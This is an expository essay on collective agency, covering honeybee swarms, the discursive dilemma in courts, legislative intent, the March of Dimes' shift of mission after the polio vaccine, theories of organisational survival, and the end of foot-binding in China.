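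Colonies do not always choose better than their members. Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues reported in 2013 that ant colonies were better than lone ants at telling apart two nests of similar brightness, but lone ants did better when the difference was obvious. Recruitment can commit a colony to a nest that a few ants accepted by mistake, whereas a lone ant can go back and correct herself.

### Why a colony is a better candidate than a herd

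George Williams, the critic of Wynne-Edwards, distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a herd of fleet deer. A herd runs fast because each deer inherited speed from ancestors that escaped predators, so the herd itself need not have evolved to be fast. But a scout's dance and stop signals make little sense except as parts of a system for finding the whole swarm a home.

Seeley and Buhrman (2001) explain this difference by selection, since groups can evolve such organisation when selection between groups outweighs selection within them. Deer in a herd compete to leave their own offspring, but worker bees leave almost none, so a scout has little to gain by promoting a poor site. Her genes reach the next generation mainly through the queen's offspring, whose survival depends on the site the swarm chooses.

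In *Capturing the Superorganism* (2009), Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen extended the mathematics of maximising agents to groups. They define a superorganism as a group that behaves as if it were maximising its own fitness. They showed that selection within the group must be negligible for a superorganism to evolve, either because the members are genetically identical or because something suppresses competition among them almost completely. Selection between groups is not enough by itself. Herds do not meet this condition, but honeybee colonies come close.

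Colonies also pass the relocation test that ordinary genes fail. Bourrat and Barron note that beekeepers routinely move whole hives, and the colonies keep growing and reproducing. But they warn that treating a colony as one agent can hide what its members are doing. Biologists once thought workers existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring, but later work showed that workers collectively control her.

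Workers also have some competing interests. They do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker shares half her genes with her own son and a quarter with a son of the queen. If the queen has mated with ten males, the worker shares on average only 15 per cent with another worker's son. Each worker would therefore gain by laying eggs herself and by preventing other workers from doing so. In *Worker Policing in the Honeybee* (1989), Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed that workers remove other workers' eggs much more often than the queen's. Visscher later estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs but produce only about 0.1 per cent of adult males.

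This policing makes the colony more unified, but Gardner and Grafen argue that it is not an adaptation of the group, because a group whose members had no competing interests would have nothing to police. The colony's unity also depends on the queen. If a colony loses her and cannot raise a replacement, many workers start laying eggs, and the colony produces a last generation of males before it dies out.

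## A court that must keep its judgments consistent

A court has to answer several related questions in each case, and its answers should be consistent with one another and with its earlier rulings. By contrast, no earlier decision restricts a honeybee swarm's choice of home. Majority voting can't guarantee consistency, even when every judge reasons perfectly. Courts therefore need some further procedure, and philosophers disagree about whether that procedure gives a court a viewpoint of its own.

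### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. List and Pettit (2002) used it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* to introduce a general problem about groups. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, she is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

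| | Was there a contract? | Did she break it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. The defendant is not liable if the judges vote on the verdict, but she is liable if they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, even though no judge has changed their opinion.

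Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) describe a version in which the judges also vote on the legal rule. All three accept it, so the contradiction lies entirely within the court's own judgments. Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons about connected questions.

The dilemma arises because different majorities support the two premises. Judges 1 and 2 believe there was a contract, judges 1 and 3 believe the defendant broke it, and only judge 1 believes both. If each judge were independently and equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the premises, this pattern would occur in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. Real judges hear the same evidence, so their views are unlikely to be independent.

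### Why no voting rule solves the problem

List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining members' judgments, whether majority voting or another, meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. It assumes that each member's judgments are complete (she accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from her other judgments, among the propositions in question). The group's judgments must also have these three properties.

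The theorem then sets three conditions on the procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's. Universal domain requires the procedure to work for every combination of judgments that rational members could hold. Anonymity requires it to give the same result if members swap judgments, so that nobody's view has special weight. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. No procedure can satisfy all three conditions and always produce complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

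The contract case is enough to show why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so the court must treat propositions with equal support alike. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two deny that both are true. The court must therefore accept all three claims or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If it accepts none, it has not accepted the denial, so completeness requires it to accept that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it. It must then accept that there was a contract, which is one of the claims it did not accept.

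Suppose a court has two judges, one who believes both premises and one who denies that both are true. Each position has one supporter, so the court must accept both positions or neither, and either choice breaks a requirement. The proof extends to larger groups by adding members in pairs with opposite views, which keeps the numbers equal. It doesn't assume majority voting, so it also covers two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even a rule that the minority wins.

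Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual preference rankings of three or more options meets a comparable set of conditions. A later paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), explains that Arrow's theorem does not apply straightforwardly to groups that judge several connected propositions at once.

### Six ways out

A group can escape the theorem by giving up any one of the six requirements. List and Pettit consider the first four options in the table workable and the last two unattractive.

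| What the group gives up | How it decides | Result in the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members discuss until their views line up | Depends on which judge changes her mind |
| Anonymity | One member decides | Whatever that judge thinks |
| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises and accept what follows | Liable |
| Completeness | The group accepts only what all members accept | No answer to any of the three questions |
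| Consistency | The group accepts every majority judgment and what follows | Both liable and not liable |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts every majority judgment but not what follows | A broken contract, but no liability |

Discussion can help even if it doesn't produce full agreement. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle then always agrees with the majority, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as hers. The three judges cannot form such a line because each is alone on one question, so all three would need to be at an end and there are only two ends.

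Requiring more than a bare majority also works if the group can leave some questions open. With *k* questions, the group's judgments are consistent if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. For three questions, that is more than two thirds, or at least seven of nine judges. Fewer than a third then reject each accepted judgment, so at least one judge accepts all of them, and her views are consistent. But a court usually cannot leave the parties without a verdict.

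Voting on the premises always produces a verdict if the number of judges is odd, and it gives the court a reason for the verdict. If the judges voted only on liability, the defendant would win, but the court could not explain why, because most judges think that there was a contract and most think that she broke it.

However, the court can then reach a verdict that most of its judges reject. List and Pettit give a more extreme example, in which three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. Each employee accepts two of these premises and rejects a different one. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and the group gives up the pay rise although all three members think it should not.

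Members may also disagree about which questions to treat as premises. A member who is sure that the defendant is not liable could infer that there was either no contract or no breach. List and Pettit find no independent way to tell which questions should be the premises, although legal doctrine often settles this for a court.

### Groups with judgments of their own

The same problem can develop over months. In List and Pettit's example, a political party decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party cannot borrow, its earlier decisions imply that it should make the cuts, but a majority may oppose them. No single vote was irrational, and many members never supported both earlier decisions. The party still has to accept the cuts, revise one of those decisions or contradict itself.

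List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups that deal with such conflicts can be agents, which form judgments and aims of their own and act on them. Such a group's judgment on an issue can't be worked out from its members' judgments on that issue alone. In the contract case, only one of the three judges thinks the defendant is liable, but voting on the premises makes the defendant liable. If judge 3 changed her mind on both premises, and thought that there was a contract but no breach, there would still be only one vote for liability, but the defendant would win because most judges would now deny the breach. The votes on liability are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine the court's verdict.

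The verdict still depends on the judges' opinions taken together. Philosophers say that the group's judgments supervene on facts about individuals, meaning that they cannot change unless something about the individuals changes. This makes the theory less mysterious than it might sound, but also leaves room to doubt whether the group is an additional agent. Pauer-Studer (2016) raises a different objection in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, arguing that List and Pettit, who define agency by how a system functions, fail to connect this with the normative side of agency, the standards that apply to agents.

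### Rovane's rational point of view

The philosopher Carol Rovane defines an agent as a rational point of view, meaning a web of beliefs, aims and dispositions to act that depend on one another for their content. An agent can therefore be identified without looking for its body or brain. Collins and Tan (2024), in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, combine this view with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its relations to other states and to behaviour. For example, a court's holding that an exchange of emails created a contract functions like a belief when it affects the court's later rulings on breach and damages. The agent must also be rational, which means that it tends, at least sometimes, to make its web more coherent, although no person or group achieves complete coherence.

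Collins and Tan apply the idea to legislatures, mainly Australia's federal parliament. Lawyers often ask what a legislature intended by a statute, but many legislators have not read the whole text, and those who vote for it may want different things. Collins and Tan answer that the legislature's procedures determine which commitments belong to it, and that legislators' private thoughts do not count. At a minimum, the commitments include the text of the bills it passes, their explanatory memoranda, the minister's speech introducing the debate, committee reports and facts that nobody would dispute in that context. They also include earlier statutes, because a new parliament does not rewrite the law from scratch.

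A dispute over Australia's Migration Act shows how this differs from counting legislators' opinions. In *Miah* (2001), the High Court ruled that the Act's code of fair procedure did not displace the older common-law rules, because parliament had not made that intention clear. Parliament then added a section describing the code as exhaustive "in relation to the matters it deals with", and the minister said the purpose was to exclude the common-law rules. In *Saeed* (2010), the court decided that the common law still protected applicants outside Australia, because the relevant provision mentioned only applicants inside the country.

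Given the *Miah* ruling and the minister's speech, Collins and Tan think the amendment makes most sense as excluding the common law for all applicants. They would hold to this reading even if every legislator had privately understood the section as the High Court later did. Anyone who thinks a legislature can intend only what its members intend will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

Another difficulty is that judges help make the legislature's commitments coherent. Parliament did some of this itself when it amended the Act after *Miah*, but when two statutes conflict, judges look for a reading that reconciles them or let the later one prevail. Collins and Tan treat these practices as ways of respecting the legislature's point of view. They argue that what a legislature intends is settled when the bill passes, although judges can draw on their own beliefs about how best to achieve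 the statute's purpose when they apply it. Even so, much of the checking for consistency happens outside the legislature. Collins and Tan also leave open whether parliamentary debates and common-law rules of interpretation belong to the legislature's point of view, and including them could change what it intended.

### Looking back to precedent

In *Institutions, Generic Agency, and the Agent-Exclusion Problem* (2020), a talk for the International Social Ontology Society (ISOS), the philosopher Joshua Rust thinks institutions might be agents in a much less demanding sense. Biologists say that a digger wasp makes a burrow in order to lay her eggs there, without implying that she deliberates. Rust suggests that if the criteria for agency in simple organisms are clear enough, some institutions might meet them too.

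Enactive philosophers have two models of minimal agency that might apply to institutions. In the forward-looking model, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, a living thing acts to keep itself in existence. In the backward-looking model, a system's norms come from its own past responses, and it acts well or badly depending on how it responds to those precedents. Rust argues that the backward-looking model suits institutions better, and that List and Pettit independently reached much the same conclusion. In List and Pettit's example, a political party is bound in September by what it decided in January and June.

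Institutions can survive a change of purpose, which is one reason to doubt the forward-looking model. Rust's *Institutional Genidentity* uses Western marriage as its main example. Wealthy Roman families used marriage to form alliances and pass on property, whereas modern couples usually marry for love. Rust argues that these can be stages of one institution because each form developed out of the one before, even though marriage's function, its rules and the rights it gave people all changed. A formal institution can remain the same institution through such changes if it has a rule for amending its rules, including that rule itself.

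Courts fit the backward-looking model especially well. Rust suggests the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "law as integrity" as a candidate. On this view, judges should decide each case by the principles that best fit and justify past legal decisions. *Roles and the Moral Practice of Precedent* explains that Dworkin treated the political community as an entity that can be faithful or unfaithful to its own principles, which are distinct from those of its officials and citizens.

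A court that follows precedent can also satisfy the test of persistence and plasticity. If one ruling conflicts with the others, later judges can overrule it, limit it to unusual facts or change the principle behind the other rulings. The court therefore tends to reach consistency, and can do so in several ways. But comparing possible rulings with past ones differs from modelling alternatives, which requires comparing their expected results. Judges can do that too, when they ask how a ruling would affect future contracts, but a court can keep its rulings consistent without doing so.

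In the discussion after his talk, Rust wrote that it was unclear whether even one group was integrated enough to be an agent in this sense. Most institutions seem to him closer to artefacts, which people design and keep for their own purposes.

### Ludwig's individualism

Kirk Ludwig holds that only the people in an institution act. In a passage Rust quotes, he writes that institutions "obviously do not constitute in any ordinary sense a thinking being". The way people talk seems to count against him. They say that the United States Supreme Court ruled against segregation, and the Court has outlived the justices who did so. Ludwig's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, is that "the Supreme Court" works like "the president", as a description that could have picked out other people. On his account, the Court is the group of everyone who is ever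 a justice, and what it does at a given time is what the justices of that time do.

One reply to Rust's talk extends this to institutions that change over time. We can decide whether two groups of people at different times form the same institution by tracing their common origin and the history that connects them. We don't have to assume that the institution is anything more than its people at each stage.

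Brian Epstein points out that a court's actions depend on more than its members. Nine people could vote exactly as the justices do and still not issue a ruling, because the justices get their power from the Constitution and the laws that set up the courts. This is a good objection to the claim that a court's actions supervene on those of its members. It is a weaker objection to individualism in general, since other people wrote those laws and continue to accept them. It also doesn't apply to Collins and Tan, who claim only that a legislature's point of view supervenes on facts about individual humans, who need not be legislators.

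András Szigeti and Seumas Miller argue that all the reasoning in the discursive dilemma takes place in individual heads. This is a reply to the objection that the dilemma refutes Ludwig because the court reaches a conclusion that most of its judges reject. Each judge thinks about the contract and the breach, votes, and accepts a procedure for combining the votes. People who commit to a procedure sometimes get a result they didn't expect or want, and this doesn't require a collective mind. The same reply covers consistency over time, because an individual judge compares a proposed ruling with an earlier one and notices the contradiction.

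This reply is right about where the reasoning happens, but it leaves open whose premises the judges use. Suppose the court has found the defendant liable, and the three judges must now decide how much she owes. Judge 3, who believes there was never a contract, must calculate the damages for breaking it, so she reasons from the court's premises instead of her own. Another participant in the ISOS discussion suggests that people constitute an institution by taking positions from its point of view, as Judge 3 does here. An individualist could answer that a novelist also reasons from a character's premises, and that doesn't make the character exist. Unlike a character's premises, the court's have consequences, since the defendant has to pay, but people enforce those consequences.

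Michael Bratman takes a position between Ludwig's and List and Pettit's. He thinks institutions can have intentions, because the decisions their rules produce can function as intentions do, guiding what members do next. Brown, in *Bratman on institutional agency*, objects that this modest basis cannot explain what an institution believes, what evidence it has or the reasons for which it acts. These matter when we evaluate an institution, such as when we ask whether a company is to blame. A court that votes only on verdicts illustrates her worry, since its order functions like an intention but no majority of its judges shares a reason for it.

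### Is consistency enough for an integrated viewpoint?

A court could be perfectly consistent without an integrated viewpoint. Suppose one panel of judges decides whether there was a contract, another decides whether the defendant broke it, and a clerk or a machine applies the rule to their answers. The verdict would always follow from the premises, even though nobody had considered the evidence on both questions.

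Applying a rule is not enough when one precedent favours the defendant and another favours her opponent. Someone has to decide which to follow, and may have to weigh fairness to people who relied on the older ruling against the merits of the newer one. When judges discuss this together and agree on a joint opinion, they weigh the court's information and aims in a single process. This comes much closer to an integrated viewpoint than anything in a honeybee swarm, but it depends on people who already have integrated viewpoints, and it is only as complete as their discussion. Ludwig could accept all of this and still deny that there is an agent beyond the individual judges.

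A more practical reason for talking about the court's judgments is that they help predict what will happen to the defendant. Two of the three judges would say she is not liable, so anyone who relied on their opinions would wrongly predict that she won't have to pay damages. The court's recorded findings are a better guide, and would be even more so if new judges joined the court and continued to follow them. If the court instead ignored its record and voted afresh on each verdict, the judges' own opinions on liability would predict the outcome, and attributing a separate judgment to the court would not improve the prediction.

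Real courts fall between these extremes. Judges often agree on a verdict but write separate opinions giving different reasons for it. Later judges then know who won, but may have no shared reasoning to follow.

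## A polio charity that changed its goal after the vaccine

The leaders of a charity can replace its whole purpose, a freedom that courts lack because their earlier rulings limit what they can decide next. President Franklin Roosevelt set up the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, a viral disease that crippled thousands of Americans, most of them children. In April 1955 a nationwide trial showed that a vaccine developed with the foundation's money was safe and effective. The foundation had achieved its goal, but it did not close. It is now the March of Dimes and works to prevent birth defects, premature birth and infant deaths.

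This looks as if the organisation's main goal had been to survive, with the fight against polio as a means. Sociologists use the term goal displacement for a related pattern, in which people in an organisation come to treat keeping it going as an end in itself. In 1955 Sheldon Messinger described the case of the Townsend movement, which had campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s. When Social Security took away much of the movement's appeal, its leaders kept up its income by selling members goods such as vitamins. David Sills, who studied the polio foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), distinguished goal displacement from a succession of goals, in which an organisation achieves one goal and takes up another.

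### What the leaders compared

*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reconstructs the decision from the foundation's archives. Planning began in 1951, as Jonas Salk was starting work on the vaccine. The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors waiting for his car to become obsolete, and he recruited an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to worry about the future. In 1954 Gallup asked 2,000 people which other health problems mattered to them, and Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 leaders of local chapters and 1,000 members of the public. Gallup and Columbia also supported Sills's study, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's review of his book, *The Volunteers*.

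Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new programme and found 16 health problems that needed urgent attention. In November 1956 he, O'Connor and two colleagues met in the Bahamas to decide. They rejected the problems of old age because O'Connor thought the public saw them as a welfare matter, and mental illness because of the stigma and because volunteers would have little to do. They chose arthritis and birth defects. Both affected children and called for rehabilitation like that for polio. The foundation's medical director also thought a virus might cause arthritis, in which case the foundation's virus research would be useful.

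These people compared the expected results of several programmes before choosing one, so the case does not by itself show an organisation seeking survival without foresight.

However, Glasser used his criteria to compare new programmes with one another, not with closing down. O'Connor thought it would be "a criminal disservice" to disband an organisation with so much experience and popularity. The way the foundation raised money also helped to determine its goal. It depended on small gifts from millions of people, so one criterion was that the problem should threaten people in every region and social class.

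### What donors did to the plan

In July 1958 O'Connor announced a programme that covered arthritis, birth defects, polio, other viral diseases and disorders of the nervous system. An official March of Dimes Q&A dates the charity's shift to birth defects to 1958, but birth defects did not become its single focus until 1965.

Donors strongly influenced the narrowing. Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years. The fall began before the new programme, which did not stop it. People saw arthritis as an inevitable part of old age and knew little about birth defects. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, owing hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. An existing arthritis charity resented the competition, and in 1964 the foundation handed its arthritis work to a reorganised version of that charity. In the next year's campaign,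 contributions rose for the first time in a decade.

O'Connor and his colleagues made each of these decisions, but the result was not in their 1958 plan. They reached it through feedback, by dropping what donors would not support.

The March of Dimes is also only one case, and a biased one. People write about it because it survived, whereas a charity that cured its disease and closed would leave less to study. To learn whether organisations tend to continue after meeting their goals, researchers would have to count those that closed as well as those that continued.

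### Survival that nobody aims at

An organisation can outlast its purpose even if nobody is trying to preserve it, because the people who would close it may leave first. Suppose a charity achieves its goal, and 60 of its 100 volunteers care only about that goal while 40 mainly enjoy the work. An immediate vote would close the charity by 60 to 40. If half of the 60 leave before the vote because they think the job is done, the 40 who enjoy the work will outvote the remaining 30 and keep the charity open, although nobody has changed their mind. Sills found that most of the polio foundation's volunteers had joined because someone asked them to, so many may have valued the work or each other's company as much as the cause. Paid staff also have their salaries as a reason to stay.

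The economist Armen Alchian (1950) applied similar reasoning to whole industries in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He argued that firms cannot choose the most profitable action because they cannot foresee the results. Those that happen to make a profit survive, and the rest disappear. He compared them to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned the route.

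This can make an industry seem to respond to events when its members do not. If wages rise, firms that already used fewer workers per machine will have lower costs and be more likely to survive, even if every manager says he has not changed the size of his workforce. After some years the average firm will use less labour.

Alchian also warned against treating a long life as evidence of skill. He used the example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if players left their games to their heirs. The number of pairs still playing falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the time. Older games therefore look sturdier, even though only luck determines how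 long they last. A game that has lasted 10 years has about a 5 per cent chance of ending in the next year, compared with about 0.5 per cent for one that has lasted 100 years.

### Routines and resistance to change

Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how success is kept or passed on. If a firm did well by accident, its managers would not know what to repeat and its rivals would not know what to copy. Winter and Richard Nelson answered in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that firms run on routines, regular ways of doing things such as setting prices or training staff, which continue when employees leave. A firm with profitable routines can expand, so those routines come to govern more of the industry's output. A firm losing money looks for new routines, often by imitating its rivals.

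The polio foundation's fundraising was a routine in this sense. Every year volunteers ran the March of Dimes, a campaign for small donations, and they kept running it after the foundation replaced the goal the campaign had originally served. In the 1970s the foundation renamed itself after the campaign.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave managers a much smaller role. They founded organisational ecology, the study of how populations of organisations change, and argued in 1984 that customers, donors and officials prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation must do things the same way each time, which also makes it hard to change. Selection should therefore favour organisations that resist change, even if none of them chose resistance as a strategy.

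Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Does organizational adaptation really matter*, using changes in the official mission statements of 142 independent US federal agencies between 1933 and 2011. Overall, agencies that changed their missions were neither more nor less likely to end, so resisting change brought no clear benefit. But agencies that changed their mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting them were about seven times as likely to end in a given year, while those that waited until two years after such a law were much less likely to end. The researchers suggest that an early change attracts attention and makes an agency look troubled. However, an agency already in trouble may both change its mission and prompt Congress to act, so the early change may not be what ends it.

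The polio foundation would be a poor example of Hannan and Freeman's theory, because it changed a great deal and survived. Without changing, it probably could not have kept raising money for a disease that people believed was beaten.

### Sorting without reproduction

Suppose there are 100 charities, half of which resist change and half of which change readily. Each year, 5 per cent of the resistant charities close, compared with 10 per cent of the others. After 20 years about 24 charities remain, and 18 of them resist change. The resistant share has risen from a half to three quarters, although no charity has become more resistant and nobody has founded a new charity.

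The charities are sorted by survival alone. This counts as selection in the broad sense, but it lacks the reproduction that Darwin's theory requires. The spiny cacti left offspring that also had spines, so their number could grow. The number of resistant charities in the example falls from 50 to 18, and their share rises only because the others disappear faster.

Sorting also builds much less, since it can only keep what already exists. Suppose a charity needs ten features to last a century, and each of 500 charities has an even chance of having each feature. Only about one charity in 1,024 has all ten, so probably none of the 500 does, and sorting cannot produce one. But about 27 of them have at least eight. If founders of new charities copy those 27 with small variations, each copy needs at most two more features, and with enough copies some will acquire them. Peter Godfrey-Smith makes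 this point about evolution in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), where he explains that multiplying a good design creates more places where the next improvement can occur.

Philosophers disagree about whether populations of organisations evolve in this fuller sense. Hannan and Freeman's theory covers new organisations as well as failures, but it does not explain how the new ones inherit anything from the successful ones. Reydon and Scholz conclude that the theory is not Darwinian, because it defines a population as organisations with the same form, whereas biologists define one by ties such as common descent. Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, accepts much of this but thinks the theory is only incomplete. She borrows the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which are copied, and interactors,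 whose success or failure determines which replicators spread. In biology these are typically genes and organisms, and in business they could be routines and firms.

Under Dollimore's proposal, organisations that never reproduce can still evolve, but only if people copy routines accurately enough for improvements to accumulate. A charity can easily copy the idea of a door-to-door collection but would have more trouble copying 3,100 local chapters.

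### How often companies and agencies end

Sorting can't have much effect unless organisations end fairly often. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, counting a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. About half of any group died within ten years, and the risk was roughly the same at every age and in every type of business. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent, so many of the companies' routines must have continued under other owners.

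Strong sorting would make the risk of closing fall over time rather than stay constant. In the example of the 100 charities, the share closing each year falls from 7.5 per cent at the start to 6.3 per cent after 20 years, because the fragile ones close first. The listed companies showed no clear decline. Perhaps they had already been through the hardest sorting before they joined the stock market, or perhaps the problems of age offset its effect. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they were first listed lasted longer, so survival was not entirely luck.

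Luck could still explain why many old companies have survived. If companies had a half-life of ten years, about one in a thousand would last a century and one in a million would last two, even if none was better at surviving than the others.

Government agencies are reputed to last forever, partly because of a flawed count. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of 421 US agencies had ended. He had compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those in 1973, so he missed every agency that began and ended between those years. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 agencies created after 1945 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. That is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62.

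| Organisations | Period | How many ended | What counted as ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed North American companies (Daepp and colleagues) | 1950–2009 | Half within about 10 years | Reporting no more sales |
| US agencies created after 1945 (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | 251 of 426 | Abolition, or a new name, location and function |
| Independent US agencies (Boin and colleagues) | 1933–2011 | 74 of 142 | Abolition, division, absorption or merger |

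Politics strongly affected which agencies lasted. Lewis found that an agency's risk of ending was about two thirds higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it began. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order. Competition for limited money and political support also mattered. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) found that the number of existing agencies helped to explain the survival of the 142 independent ones.

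An agency's work often continues after the agency closes. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining tasks to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The polio foundation is the opposite case, because the organisation continued after its original function ended. Anyone proposing a theory about what survives therefore has to specify whether it concerns organisations, their routines or their purposes.

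### Elster's demand for a feedback loop

A functional explanation accounts for something by its useful effects, as when a biologist says that cacti have spines because spines keep grazing animals away. The philosopher Jon Elster thought that social scientists offered such explanations far too freely. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he set out five conditions for explaining a pattern of behaviour by its benefit to a group:

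1. The behaviour produces the effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who behave in this way do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise the effect, or does not recognise what causes it.
5. The effect keeps the behaviour going, through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

The foundation's change of goal fails the third and fourth conditions, because its leaders chose new diseases partly to keep the foundation going. Elster would consider this an ordinary explanation by people's intentions. The annual campaign fails them too, even though its loop is easy to trace, with gifts paying for the organisation that ran the next campaign. This objection applies less to norms that no organisation runs, such as foot-binding. Alchian's account has the right form, because firms follow rules of thumb, competition removes those whose rules lose money, and no manager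 needs to know why the remaining rules work.

G. A. Cohen, who had defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), replied that people can have good evidence for such an explanation before they know how it works. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals had certain features because these were useful, even without a correct account of the mechanism. Suppose researchers found that charities take up new goals when this would keep them going, and rarely do so otherwise. Cohen would count this as evidence that charities change their goals *because* doing so helps them survive, whether the mechanism was planning, the departure of volunteers or something else.

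Elster answered that a third factor could produce the same pattern. An able leader like O'Connor might make a charity both more likely to try a new goal and more likely to succeed with it. New goals would then appear mostly where they would help, but their helpfulness would not cause them.

Cohen is right that we can have evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. With organisations, though, several mechanisms are plausible, and they lead to different predictions. If charities outlive their goals because of planning, a charity whose leaders want to close it should close. If they do so because the volunteers who would close them leave first, such a charity may carry on against its leaders' wishes.

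A study of the foundation's chapters could satisfy Elster. Suppose some chapters held sociable meetings and others did not, and volunteers went to the sociable ones to see their friends, with no thought of preserving the foundation. Researchers would need records of every chapter, including those that closed. They would have to show that sociable meetings kept volunteers from leaving, that chapters with more volunteers raised more money and stayed open, and that staying open allowed the meetings to continue. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as a popular local organiser who livened up the meetings and brought in donations. If the leaders had also been unaware of these effects, all five conditions would hold.

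## Foot-binding: how a norm lasted for centuries and then ended quickly

Foot-binding had no leaders who could choose a new goal for it, as the March of Dimes did. For centuries, Chinese mothers bent their young daughters' smaller toes under the foot and wrapped the foot tightly so that it could not grow. In the most severe form, the arch broke. The custom probably began among palace dancers in the tenth or eleventh century and spread to the lower classes. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish it in 1665 and failed. In the early twentieth century, it disappeared from many places within a generation.

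### Binding and the marriage market

*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) argues that foot-binding was a convention, a practice that is each person's best choice only because others follow it. Driving on the left was also a convention in Sweden until the country switched to the right in 1967, a change no driver could have started alone.

Mackie thinks binding began as a way for emperors and other rich men to keep their many consorts from straying. Families that hoped to marry their daughters into higher-ranking families imitated it, and the families below imitated them. Once parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with unbound feet, parents who stopped binding on their own risked leaving their daughter unmarried. So the practice could continue among people who had no consorts to guard.

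Suppose a daughter with bound feet is worth 6 to her family and a daughter with unbound feet is worth 10*q*, where *q* is the share of families who would accept her as a bride. If half of families would accept her, leaving her feet unbound is worth only 5, so her parents bind them. When *q* is below 0.6, every family binds and gets 6, although every family would get 10 if *q* were 1. If families become more willing to accept unbound brides as they see more of them, *q* will tend to fall to 0 if it starts below 0.6 and rise to 1 if it starts above 0.6.

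Parents also had little chance to find out if they were wrong about *q*. To learn whether an unbound daughter could marry, a family had to leave one unbound. Mackie calls this a belief trap, a belief that people do not test because they think the test would do too much harm.

### The pledge societies

In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons provided husbands for the unbound girls. If members of a congregation mostly married one another and eight in ten had pledged, *q* would be 0.8 for their daughters, even if almost nobody else in the province would accept an unbound bride. Chinese reformers adopted the method, and a society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

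The reformers also told people about the harm binding did and pointed out that the rest of the world did not bind feet. If this lowered the value of a bound daughter from 6 to 4, the tipping point would drop from 0.6 to 0.4, and a movement that had been too small to tip the marriage market might then be large enough.

Mackie's full model adds that bound feet give a girl more of an advantage when fewer girls have them. In the example, a bound daughter might be worth 6 + 2*q*. Families who pledge together are then better off than under universal binding once *q* passes 0.6, but a single family would still gain by binding until *q* reaches 0.75. On Mackie's own curves, the temptation to break the pledge lasts until the second threshold, although he writes that it disappears at the first. Between the two, the shame of breaking a public promise would therefore have to keep families from binding.

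Mackie's best figures on the decline come from a survey that compared women of different ages in Tinghsien, a conservative rural county south of Beijing. Of the women born in 1889, 99 per cent had bound feet, compared with 94 per cent of those born in 1899 and none of those born in 1919. Mothers usually started binding when a girl was six to eight, so nearly all girls in Tinghsien were still being bound in about 1906, and none were by about 1926. That is fast for such an old custom, but later than in the cities, where Mackie places the end of binding between 1895 and 1912.

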